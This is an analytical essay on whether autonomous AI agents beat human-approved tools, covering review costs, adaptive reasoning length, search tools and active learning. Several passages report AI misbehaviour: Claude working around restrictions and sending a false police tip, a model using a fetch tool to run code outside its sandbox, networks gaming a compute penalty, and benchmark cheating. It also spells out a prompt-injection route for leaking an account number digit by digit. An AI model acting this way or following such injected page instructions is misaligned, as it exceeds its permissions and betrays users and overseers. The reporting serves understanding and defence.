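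Checking is worth its cost when the errors it catches are expensive enough. If a review costs $50 and catches a serious error once in a thousand tasks, it pays for itself when such errors cost more than $50,000 on average. A wrong drug dose could easily cost that much, but a typo on an internal web page would not. Human review can also catch problems that automatic tests miss. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI code changes that had passed the tests in a standard benchmark, for reasons such as poor quality and ignored conventions.

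Speed also makes errors larger. In August 2012, a faulty update to the automated trading system of Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent out millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern finds the disaster unsurprising, since no firm of this kind could be profitable with many people involved in its trading decisions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate safeguards. Knight was liable, as companies generally are when software acts on their behalf, and a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to require human approval before the agent acts.

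Gwern doubts, though, that reviewers will stay able to find errors, because people who only approve a machine's choices lose practice and end up introducing more errors than they fix. He sees signs that heavy workloads are turning the overseers of American military drones into rubber stamps. Requiring a signature would then still take time but add little safety.

### Drexler's narrow services

The engineer Eric Drexler raised a different economic objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Customers want particular things done, such as a translation, a circuit design or a car journey. Developers can build a service for each, with a limited task and limited resources, and AI can help them build new services as needed. Together, these services could do everything a general-purpose agent could, and Drexler saw little added value in combining those abilities in a single system with its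 own long-term goals.

Drexler's objection conflicts with Gwern's economic argument less than it seems to, because he objects only to general agents with lasting goals. Amdahl's law gives a reason to remove the person from the process, but it doesn't favor any particular kind of system as the replacement. A narrow service can also act without asking anyone, as a self-driving taxi does.

Judging by the record since 2025, Drexler was closer to right about the products than about the technology underneath them. The first agents to sell well were products for a single trade, and a coding agent typically receives a task, finishes it and stops, much like one of the services he described. But the same general language models run both these products and ordinary chatbots, so companies did not build a separate narrow AI for every task.

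### The bill for unintended actions

Some drawbacks of autonomy became visible in autumn 2026. In "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", Anthropic (October 2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in tests and in use by staff. Usually it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, one model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune (October 2026) reported in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

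OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

Neither restriction covers the agents that customers use, so they are weak evidence that the market is retreating from autonomy. But they do point to a harm that comparing one task with and without review leaves out. One unapproved action can stop a whole company's most important work for eleven days, whereas the delay from review is small and predictable.

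### The four tests

| Test | Software | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system itself make the choice? | Yes for the steps within a task; people choose the task and the permissions | The same where agents are in use |
| Did it learn from results how to choose? | Largely, with automatic tests as feedback | Less, because results are slow or hard to score |
| Does this beat a fixed rule at equal cost? | Probably on easily reversed tasks, but no direct trial | Yes in chess; mostly unknown elsewhere |
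| Is it in ordinary use in leading systems? | Yes | In part |

The fixed rule here is that a person approves every step. A fair trial would give the same model the same tasks with and without that rule, and measure the hours of human work and the damage from mistakes. METR's trials compare AI with no AI, or one model with another, and the code-share figures include no comparison. Experienced Claude Code users give blanket approval more often, which hints that approving every step isn't worth the effort for much everyday programming. But they chose which sessions to run that way, and they were still there to interrupt.

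## Choosing how much to compute

Gwern argues that agents end up more intelligent, starting with the choices made inside a single computation, before there is any answer for a person to approve. He groups several of these choices together, including which parts of the input to give more weight (attention), which part of the network to send work to (routing), and whether to keep computing for longer on a hard problem (adaptive computation). Only adaptive computation changes how much work the system does from one question to the next.

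### Attention and routing

To predict the word after "The dog that chased the cats", a language model has to pick up that the subject is the dog. Attention gives each earlier token a score, s, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over all the tokens)

If "dog" scores 2 and two other tokens score 0, "dog" gets about 79% and the others about 11% each. The network mixes information from the tokens in these proportions, which makes "was" more likely than "were" as the next word.

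The network learns how to score tokens in pretraining. The shares change smoothly with the network's weights, so after each prediction the training program can calculate which small adjustments to the weights would have improved the prediction. This doesn't require a reward or trying out alternatives. A model trained only to predict text therefore has attention, and so does any tool built on it.

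That makes attention a hard case for the argument. Gwern was right that networks with attention would do better than networks without it, but the benefit isn't limited to agents. His category is also wide enough to include the gates that control what an older kind of network, the LSTM, keeps in memory. He describes attention as a way to compute less on unimportant parts of the input, but the ordinary version doesn't reduce computation, because the network has to score every earlier token, even those it then almost ignores.

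Some early attention designs made an all-or-nothing choice, such as looking at one patch of an image and skipping the rest. Developers trained them with RL because such a choice doesn't change smoothly with the weights. The smooth version used in transformers became dominant, and it resembles an agent's choice less.

Routing comes a little closer to what Gwern had in mind. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small router scores several sub-networks for each token and sends the token only to the few that score highest. If there are 64 sub-networks and each token goes to two, the developer gets a much larger network for a small increase in computation. The router's selection saves computation, but it usually picks as many sub-networks for an easy token as for a hard one. The router also learns during pretraining, often with a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same few sub-networks,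 so a pure predictor can have one too.

### A charge for every step

Deciding how long to work raises a problem of its own. If training rewards only accuracy, Gwern notes, a network that can take another step will always take it. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, dealt with this by adding a charge. The network repeats a calculation, and each time it also produces a number between 0 and 1. It stops when these numbers add up to almost 1. Training then minimises:

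error + τ × ponder cost

The ponder cost is the number of steps plus a small remainder, and the developer sets its weight, τ. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applied the same penalty to an image network, which learned to stop earlier as a result.

With a charge in place, another step is worth taking only if it improves the answer by more than it costs. Suppose the chance of a correct answer rises like this:

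| Steps | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 40% |
| 3 | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 93% | 60% |

If a step must raise accuracy by 10 percentage points to be worth taking, the system should stop after one step on the easy question and after three on the hard one. It would then average 72.5% correct, whereas dividing the same four steps equally between the questions would average only 66%.

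Penalizing computation can create loopholes. Graves also tried treating each number as a probability of stopping and penalizing the expected number of steps. The networks learned to set the first number just below the stopping threshold, hold the rest at zero for as long as they needed, and then stop. The penalty was low because the formula treated them as almost certain to have stopped after one step, but they ran for many more. *PonderNet* (2021) later weighted the error at each step by the probability of stopping there, so a good answer at a step where the network is very unlikely to stop does little to reduce the total error.

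Today's reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, work more simply. They are language models that write out their reasoning before their answer, and they control how much they compute by when they end the reasoning. RL shapes that decision along with everything else in the output, and developers can penalize length in the reward if they want to.

### Effort levels and hard caps

Anthropic splits the decision between Claude and the person using it. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude judges from each request whether to think before answering, and for how long. It may answer a simple factual question without thinking. Users choose an effort level from low to max rather than a number of thinking tokens, and developers also set a hard cap on the total output. At low effort Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, at high effort it almost always thinks, and at max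 there is no limit on how deeply it thinks.

The effort level works much like the price τ. Gwern wrote that the right charge would depend on the cost of computing and on how useful the results are to people, and here a person makes that judgement. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, calls the level a signal and "not a strict token budget", because Claude still thinks about hard enough problems at low effort. Developers can't switch thinking off in Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises starting at high, which brings most of the gain in capability. Max costs more than the level below it, often for only a small improvement.

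Anthropic also offers the effort selector in its consumer app, so this kind of choice is in everyday use. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the level in its coding agent affects how much Claude thinks, how many files it reads, how much it checks, and how far it gets through a task before coming back to the user. The setting therefore also partly controls how autonomously Claude works.

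The hard cap covers thinking and answer together, so a model that thinks for too long can have too few tokens left to answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) derives that the best division gives thinking more tokens until the gain from one more is no greater than the loss from making the answer one token shorter. Its system first tries every question without thinking, within 512 tokens, then gives the remaining questions 4,096 tokens to think and 512 to answer. People wrote that rule, though, and the model does not influence it.

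### A small model that picks its own mode

Small models make it easier to test whether a learned choice beats a fixed amount of thinking. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to start each response with one of three words: NoThink, Short or Long. The reward for a correct answer was 1 after Long. It started at 1.3 after NoThink and shrank with every token, and it started at 1.2 after Short and shrank more slowly. NoThink therefore gave the highest reward for correct answers of up to about 800 tokens, and Short gave the highest from there to about 3,000. In training, a NoThink answer that ran past 1,024 tokens or a Short answer that ran past 3,000 counted as wrong.

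On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the trained model got 78.2% right using 2,810 tokens on average, while the original model got 79.6% right using 4,743. The trained model was never given the problems' difficulty ratings, but it mostly used NoThink for the easiest level and Long for the hardest.

The researchers also trained three models that could use only one mode each, so the model that chooses its own mode can be compared with random choice. A weighted coin flip could decide which of two single-mode models answers each question, with the odds set so that the average length matches that of the model that chooses for itself. The last column below gives the accuracy of the best such mix, calculated from the published averages.

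| Test | Average tokens | Model picks the mode | Coin picks the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2,810 | 78.2% | 75.1% |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 459 | 78.1% | 76.4% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (hard competition problems) | 10,716 | 24.9% | 24.5% |

The learned choice does better on the first two tests. On AIME the difference is too small to mean much, probably because nearly every problem needs long reasoning, so there is little choice to make.

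On GSM8K the model used 76% fewer tokens than the original, but its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.1%. The model that always used Long was more accurate on all three tests. So the result supports the modest claim in Gwern's list, that networks with adaptive computation will be faster at a given accuracy, but it doesn't show that choosing how much to compute makes a model more capable.

The choice was also hard to teach. In an earlier attempt with two modes on Countdown, a number puzzle, the model always settled on a single mode within 30 to 50 training steps, and the reward settings determined which one. Long reasoning solved almost no puzzles that short reasoning couldn't, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. For the maths version, Kassenaar and colleagues made the model try every mode at first and gave extra credit to modes it was neglecting. The model did learn from results,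 though people had carefully arranged the training that produced them.

*When2Think* (Shim, Kim et al., 2026) reports a bigger improvement from training the same original model to decide both whether to think and for how long. On AIME 2024, the share of problems it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, while its token use fell by 28%. Much of this improvement probably comes from the additional training rather than the choice, because DeepScaleR, a model trained on the same problems without a choice of modes, solved 58% with even fewer tokens. On easy school problems, the *When2Think* model was more accurate than the original but used 78% more tokens.

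### Thinking past the right answer

A model that decides when to stop reasoning can also stop too late. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) cut off models' reasoning after each step and made them answer immediately. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Alibaba's open model Qwen3 ended with the right answer on 55.8% of questions. On another 22.1%, it gave the right answer when cut off earlier but a wrong one at the end, so stopping at the right time on every question would have raised its accuracy to 77.9%.

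That 22.1% is best read as an upper limit, because Qwen3 took about 125 reasoning steps on these questions, and a model that switches between a few options will sometimes land on the right one by luck. Caldarella and colleagues counter that models lost right answers more often on questions without fixed options, where lucky guesses are rarer. But in the text-only tests those questions also took about three times as many steps, which gave the models more chances to reach the right answer and then drop it. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested answers repeatedly at each point in the reasoning of six open models and found a smaller loss, with final accuracy 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak.

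A simple stopping rule doesn't recover the lost answers. Caldarella and colleagues tested models that handle images as well as text, ending the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the reasoning by about half, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Some of the models would have later corrected a wrong answer that had stayed the same for that long.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic result in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They forced DeepSeek-R1-32B to reason for set lengths on AIME problems, and say that beyond about 7,000 tokens it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. But their counts can't be right as described. Each count is supposed to cover all changes from a given length to the end, so it should shrink as the starting point moves later. Instead, right-to-wrong changes grow from 61 at 8,000 tokens to 79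 at 12,000. The paper's accuracy figures show a much milder decline, from 55.8% at 12,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000.

### One budget for a whole exam

Allocating computation well is harder when several questions share one budget. In the worked example above, a third step on the hard question was more valuable than a second step on the easy one. If the easy question were worth ten times as many points, the opposite would be true. The system has to compare the value of the next step on each question, and give up on a question that is using too much computation.

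Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this with maths exams. The model saw all the questions and their point values at the start and had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip questions and return to them. The researchers measured how the tokens spent on a question correlated with its position, difficulty and value. A correlation of −1 with position would mean that each question got fewer tokens than the one before it, and 0 would mean no relationship.

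| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Tokens and point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Score compared with an equal split | +2.6 points | −0.4 points | −5.0 points |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order until they ran out of tokens. In the 20-question exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on fewer than five questions. In one set of 10-question exams, the models spent about a third of their tokens on questions they had also failed when given up to 40,960 tokens for each question alone.

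Question order affected scores even when it should have made no difference. In one condition, where easy questions carried the most points, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro scored 16 to 19 points lower on average when the same questions came hardest first. Telling models to plan their use of compute led most of them to attempt more questions, but not to favour those worth more points. Fan and colleagues found a similar dependence on question order in exams about short computer programs.

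The equal split in the last row of the table gave each question its own prompt and an equal share of the tokens. At 20 questions, it beat the shared budget for every model tested. Part of that advantage may come from the separate prompts, which keep a model from confusing one question with another. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that the models can usefully divide a budget themselves.

Fan and colleagues tested seven models: two DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They did not test any Claude, GPT or Gemini models, which may do better. A likely reason for the poor results is that reasoning models usually train on one question at a time and get no reward for leaving a question unfinished.

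Outside programs can do part of this job. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small separate network to predict, from a model's internal activity, how much each question would gain from more tokens. A program then used these predictions to divide the budget. This beat an equal split at average budgets of 16 to 96 tokens per question, but did worse at larger ones. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) describes another such program, CLEAR, which gives no tokens to questions that aren't worth attempting and helps most when the budget is tight. Dividing computation by need can therefore help, and a model's internal activity contains some of the information required. In both systems, however, the outside program decides how many tokens the model can use.

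Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the product feature closest to the exam. A developer sets a token budget for a whole task, which may involve many steps, and Claude sees a running countdown. The feature is still in beta, and Claude may exceed the budget when stopping halfway through an action would do more harm than finishing it. Anthropic presents it as a way for Claude to prioritise its work and finish cleanly, for example by summarising its findings before the tokens run out, but a model could learn to finish on time without learning which part of the task deserves the most thought.

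### Within a question and across questions

| Test | Within a question | Across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system itself make the choice? | Yes, within the effort level and cap that people set | Yes in the exam; no where an outside program divides the budget |
| Did it learn from results how to choose? | Yes in the small maths models, with rewards designed to teach it | No sign of it in the seven models tested |
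| Does this beat a fixed rule or random choice at equal cost? | Yes in one small model where difficulty varied; unknown for leading models | Slightly at 5 questions, no at 20 |
| Is it in ordinary use in leading systems? | Yes | Only as an advisory budget in beta |

The better results in the left-hand column support Gwern's argument less than they seem to, because a tool in Karnofsky's sense can also decide how long to think. Dividing a compute budget matters more for agents. A chatbot's user decides which question to ask next, but an agent on a long task must decide for itself whether to check its last step, start the next one or abandon an approach that isn't working.

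## Looking things up and running programs while answering

Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's knowledge ends in June 2026, so it couldn't work out who won a football match that August however long it reasoned, but it could find out with one web search. Gwern counted looking things up among the ways that agents become more intelligent, because a system that can consult a database, an outside program or the internet should answer better than one that relies only on its weights.

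Gwern's main examples were neural networks with a separate memory that they read from and wrote to while working on a problem. These networks were hard to train for the same reason that early all-or-nothing attention was.

The systems of 2026 do this more simply. A language model writes a request in ordinary text, and a surrounding program runs the search or code and adds the output to the model's input. The model then continues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two earlier reasoning models trained with RL, describes them using tools in the middle of their reasoning. They could search the web, run Python code, or crop an image to look at one part of it.

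### Lookups with side effects

This mechanism covers actions an AI takes to improve its answer, such as searching, reading files, running a calculation or consulting stored notes. Booking a flight doesn't count, because its purpose is to change something in the world. But an action meant only to learn something can still have other effects, as three cases show.

A search in a paid database spends the user's money, but it belongs in this section because its only purpose is to help answer the question. Most users would want a limit on how many searches the system can buy.

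A script that writes a file may or may not change something people rely on. Saving intermediate results in a temporary folder doesn't, but overwriting the user's accounts does, even if the model did it only to add up a column. Notes are a milder case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model, in the company's coding product Codex, can keep notes when a session grows longer than the text it can process at once, and can also search earlier parts of the session. The notes last longer than a scratch file, but they are mainly for the model's own use.

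The third case is a query that reveals the user's plans. Suppose a company is secretly preparing to buy a rival and has its AI search for the rival's debts. The search changes nothing on the web, but it gives the search provider a record of the company's interest, and the company can't undo that disclosure.

An action's purpose therefore determines whether it counts as a lookup. But an action with a harmless purpose can still have harmful side effects, so the amount of permission it needs should depend on those effects.

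### Three searches for one date

Take the question "When was the academy founded where the architect of the Sydney Opera House trained?" A large model may know the answer already, but one that doesn't could find it in three searches:

1. It searches for the architect of the opera house and finds Jørn Utzon.
2. It searches for Utzon's education and finds the Royal Danish Academy of Fine Arts in Copenhagen.
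3. It searches for the academy's founding and finds the year 1754.

The model had to read the result of each query before it could write the next one. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) calls the first two steps "bridge retrieval" because they find the names that connect the question to the answer. It calls the third step "answer retrieval". Researchers call questions like this "multi-hop".

Older systems usually searched once. A program found the passages that most resembled the text of the question and gave them to the model along with the question. In this example, it would find plenty about the opera house and probably Utzon's name. A history of the Danish academy is unlikely to mention Sydney, so the passage with the date would rank far down the list. Fetching enough passages to include it would also bring in a lot of irrelevant text.

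When a model searches in steps, a mistake in one step carries over to the next. Utzon left the Sydney Opera House project in 1966, and Peter Hall led the team that finished it. A model that identified Hall as the architect would look up the University of Sydney and confidently answer 1850. It could still recover if it detected the mistake and went back a step.

### Learning how to search

A developer can get this behaviour without any training by instructing the model to reason, search, read, and search again if something is missing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) contrasts such prompted methods with Search-R1, which uses RL. In Search-R1, the model writes its own queries over a fixed collection of documents and gets a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the correct one. Queries that tend to lead to right answers therefore become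 more likely, even though they are not rewarded directly. Training leaves the retrieved text out of the weight updates because the model did not write it.

Exact matching is strict, so a model that writes "in 1754" gets no credit if the correct answer is "1754". A related method, ReSearch, gives partial credit for overlapping words. It uses the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the model's words that are correct and the fraction of the correct answer's words that the model included. For "in 1754" these fractions are a half and one, which gives an F1 of about 0.67.

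*SIGHT* (2026) compared learned search with prompted search on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5. On the 3-billion-weight version, a prompted method called Search-o1 answered 25.15% of the questions correctly. Using RL to train the model to reason without search gave 21.45%. SIGHT, which uses RL to train the model to search, got 33.44% on questions that need several lookups and 42.45% on questions that need one. Even the lower score is about 8 points above the prompted method's. On the 7-billion-weight version, SIGHT reached 40.66%, compared with 26.38% for RL without search.

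The search engine and RL both seem to matter, since neither did as well alone. But better searching can't explain all of SIGHT's lead over Search-o1, because training also teaches a model to read the results more carefully and to give short answers in the expected form, and Search-o1 had no such training. A model trained for equally long with one fixed search per question would have been a better comparison.

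Learning to search is also harder when a question takes several steps, because a single reward at the end doesn't show which query helped. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) tested TriGRPO, a method designed to credit the helpful steps better than GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

| Size of model | Questions | GRPO | TriGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | Multi-hop | 11.3% | 26.6% |
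| 1.5 billion weights | Single lookup | 43.3% | 49.6% |
| 3 billion weights | Multi-hop | 31.8% | 38.3% |
| 3 billion weights | Single lookup | 48.3% | 52.1% |

The improvement was at least about twice as large on multi-hop questions. This fits the idea that choosing the next query is a separate skill, and it also shows how badly ordinary RL can teach that skill to a small model. Developers sometimes give the model more help. *Search-GRT* (2026) uses information about the correct answer to narrow down what the search engine returns during training, so the model sees successful searches more often.

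### The same exam with and without tools

The best evidence on leading models comes from developers who run the same test twice. Anthropic did this with Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists, and ArXivMath, a set of problems from recent mathematics papers. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
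|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| ArXivMath | Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the tools were web search, a program for opening pages, and code execution. Fable 5.1 could use up to a million tokens per question with or without the tools. The tools cut Fable 5.1's wrong answers by about a tenth and Opus 5's by about a sixth. Perhaps they helped the stronger model less because it had already learned more of what it could have looked up, but three models from one company are too few to establish that.

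These gains are modest, and would probably be larger on ordinary questions. The exam excludes questions that a quick internet search can answer, which are the ones where search helps most. ArXivMath left little room for improvement, since 179 of the 196 attempts (four at each of 49 problems) were correct without tools. With tools, 184 were correct. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the training text included some of the papers, which would leave even less for the tools to add.

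Web access creates an opposite bias, because a model may find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had Opus 5 review every transcript, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Such checks miss a few cases, as when Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's with-tools score from 53.1% to 53.0% in that model's system card (2026) after an improved check found three more instances of cheating. An error of that size can't explain a gain of four to seven points.

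Searching supplies missing facts and running code allows exact calculation, but the results don't separate the effects of the two. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* notes that Python tools helped every model considerably on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design.

A better model can matter more than access to tools. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, lower than Fable 5.1 scored without them, although the two companies' set-ups may differ. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% with tools for that newer model. It gives no score for the model without tools, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better searching.

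### An AI that can only read

Karnofsky already allowed his tool AI some safe, pre-approved ways of fetching data. A modern version could search the web, open pages, and perhaps run calculations in an isolated workspace, then print an answer and stop. Its user would approve lookups as a category, since approving 30 of them individually at 20 seconds each would take ten minutes.

This AI would probably keep nearly all of the gain in Anthropic's paired scores, because the exams require only answers. It would keep less if it couldn't run code, but these scores don't show how much less. So, as with thinking time, a tool that acts only to inform itself can get most of the benefit.

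It is hard to restrict a model to only reading web pages. During internal testing, Anthropic found that if a program for opening web pages accepted any address the model wrote, the model could use it to send its own JavaScript code to public web services. Those services would run the code on their own computers, outside the isolated environment, where it could make any web request. Anthropic responded by letting the model open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results or as links on earlier pages. Fable 5.1's with-tools score comes from runs with this restriction, so tools still improve the score under a fairly strict limit.

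A read-only AI is less valuable because it can explain how to do a task, but a person then has to do it. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra for such tasks, including filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

It also loses some information. A supplier may quote a price only after someone submits a form, and a colleague may know something that no document contains.

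### Wasted searches and hostile pages

More searching doesn't reliably mean better answers. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), one search agent averaged 49.49% correct with 1.72 searches per question, while another averaged 49.12% with 2.99, or 74% more searches. The two agents differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that every extra search was useless, but it shows that the number of searches is a poor measure of skill.

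The reward in Search-R1 does not penalise extra searches, so training does not discourage unnecessary ones. Each search makes the user wait and may cost them money, and the text it adds can make the model less likely to use what it had already learned.

Some of that text is wrong, and some is malicious. A page can contain instructions aimed at any AI that reads it, such as an order to ignore the user's question and do something else. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a test of whether hostile tools and users can hijack the model into tasks such as sending email or leaking private data. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 resists hidden instructions better than any earlier Anthropic model on one external test, though this doesn't guarantee that it will always resist them.

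An AI with read-only access can't send the email, but it may still leak the data. A hostile page could tell the model to open a web address that ends in the user's account number, which the site's owner would then find in the site's records. Anthropic's rule about addresses prevents this simple version, but an attacker could get around it by listing one address for each digit and getting the model to open them in the right order. A read-only AI can also pass on false information from a page, and the harm then depends on whether whoever gets the answer checks it.

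### What the four tests show

Leading models decide for themselves whether to search, what to type and which result to open, within the tools and limits that people give them. Such models are also in ordinary use. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and promotes it for online research. It gets 91.5% right on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

Search-R1 provides clear evidence that small models can learn how to search from outcomes, since its reward depends only on the final answer. The evidence for the leading models is less direct. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini with large-scale RL and they searched while reasoning, so the training probably shaped how they searched. But developers rarely publish enough detail to separate the effect of RL from imitation of human examples.

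The evidence is weakest on whether agents beat fixed routines when both have the same resources. Anthropic's paired scores compare models with and without tools, but a fixed routine could have used the same tools. SIGHT beat prompted search by a wide margin, but it also had extra training. A fair trial would give two copies of a model the same amount of training and the same number of searches, then let one choose its own queries while a fixed routine chose the other's.

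## Choosing what to learn from

Choosing training data has a lasting effect on what a model can do, because training changes the model's weights. A web search can help the model answer one question but leaves the weights unchanged. Gwern expected an image classifier to gain more as its range of choices grew, from picking among the pictures in its data set, to requesting new kinds of pictures, to searching Google Images for the most informative picture.

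His mathematical support comes from active learning, in which the learner picks which examples to see or have labelled. He cites a toy problem where this cuts the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of e from order 1/e to order log(1/e).

### Ten labels instead of a thousand

Suppose a factory has heated metal parts to different temperatures, and any part heated above some threshold will now break under load. The only way to label a part as breaking or not is to test it, which uses it up, so labels are expensive even though unlabelled parts are cheap.

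If the learner tests parts at random, the threshold could lie anywhere between the hottest part that held and the coolest part that broke. After n tests, that gap contains roughly 1/n of all the parts, so reaching an error rate of e takes on the order of 1/e tests, or about 1,000 for e = 0.001.

A learner that picks its tests can line up 1,000 parts by temperature and test the middle one. If it breaks, the threshold is lower, and the learner can ignore the hotter half. Each test halves the number of places where the threshold could be, from 1,000 to 500 to 250. Ten tests are enough, because 2 to the power 10 is 1,024. Reaching an error rate of e with this binary search takes about log₂(1/e) tests. An error rate of one in a million therefore takes about 20 chosen tests, or about a million random ones.

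*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) starts from the same kind of threshold and shows how easily the saving disappears, even when every label is correct. In its example, the data lie on a circle and a straight line separates the two classes. If the line cuts off a slice containing a thousandth of the data, there are about 1,000 places where that slice could be. A label from outside the slice rules out only one of them, so the learner has to check about 500 places to have an even chance of finding the slice, however it chooses them.

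If the two classes are closer in size, a few random labels will include a member of each, and binary search then finds both boundaries quickly. Active learning is therefore good at refining a boundary the learner has roughly located, but bad at discovering something rare. Gwern is right that one example from an unfamiliar region can teach a model a lot, but the model may have to look in hundreds of such regions before it finds the one that matters.

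### When the labels are unreliable

Binary search is also fragile, because a single wrong result early on makes the learner throw away the half that contains the threshold. If one test in ten gives the wrong result, the learner can protect itself by testing seven nearly identical parts at each step and going with the majority, which is right 99.7% of the time. Ten steps then take 70 tests, still far fewer than 1,000, and succeed about 97% of the time.

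Binary search concentrates its tests near the boundary, where real labels are usually least reliable because the parts are borderline cases. Suppose parts just below the threshold break 49.9% of the time and parts just above it break 50.1% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes on the order of a million tests, much as it takes a great many plays to tell apart two slot-machine arms that pay almost the same. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to explain why an exponential saving isn't possible in general. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes a related limit on guarantees that depend only on the overall rate of noise. They can establish at most a constant-factor saving over labelling randomly chosen examples. That can still be worthwhile, since even a factor of two halves the number of labels needed.

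The exponential saving remains under milder kinds of noise. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an example with random labels in which the learner queries each midpoint until it knows the probability of a positive label to within 1/16. The number of labels then grows only slightly faster than log N, while a learner with random examples needs a number of labels proportional to N. *Interactive Machine Learning* also reports that the saving returns if the learner may decline to classify some cases. In the factory, the learner could pass parts near the threshold to an engineer.

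Gwern presents his figure as a result for a toy problem, where it is correct. But *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* calls the noise-free setting "very restrictive, and seldom relevant for practical applications". The theory gives a good reason to try choosing examples, but little idea of how much this will help a language model.

### Choosing which answers to compare

A preference label is the closest equivalent in language-model training to one of the factory's tests. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. Each label takes a person's time or another model's compute, so an active learner can save both by needing fewer labels.

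*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection of these pairs with the same number of labels. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers that the model scored furthest apart. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion weights and tasks that covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

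Active selection did not consistently improve on random selection in how often the judge preferred the trained model to the original. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and training also took about 20.2 times as long. Even at the same speed, there would have been little reason to use active selection, because its labels were no more useful.

Active selection did help in one fragile case. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average score on general tests fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another. Results varied so much between runs that some must have collapsed while others were fine. With active selection, the scores barely moved. Yet according to the paper's abstract, active selection is not significantly better than random selection at preventing such collapses. That describes the stronger models, where the difference was much smaller, better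 than it describes Gemma.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random choice does well because the model wrote all the answers itself, so they already show how it currently behaves, and because pretraining has left it needing only small corrections. If so, active learning would have less to offer in later stages of training. But the study tested only one selection rule, written by people. A rule that favored varied pairs, or one that the system learned from results, might do better.

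### Text comes with its own labels

In pretraining, the label for each token is the next token, which the text already contains, so choosing which examples to learn from saves no labeling. The scarce resource is computation, and choosing examples uses some of it.

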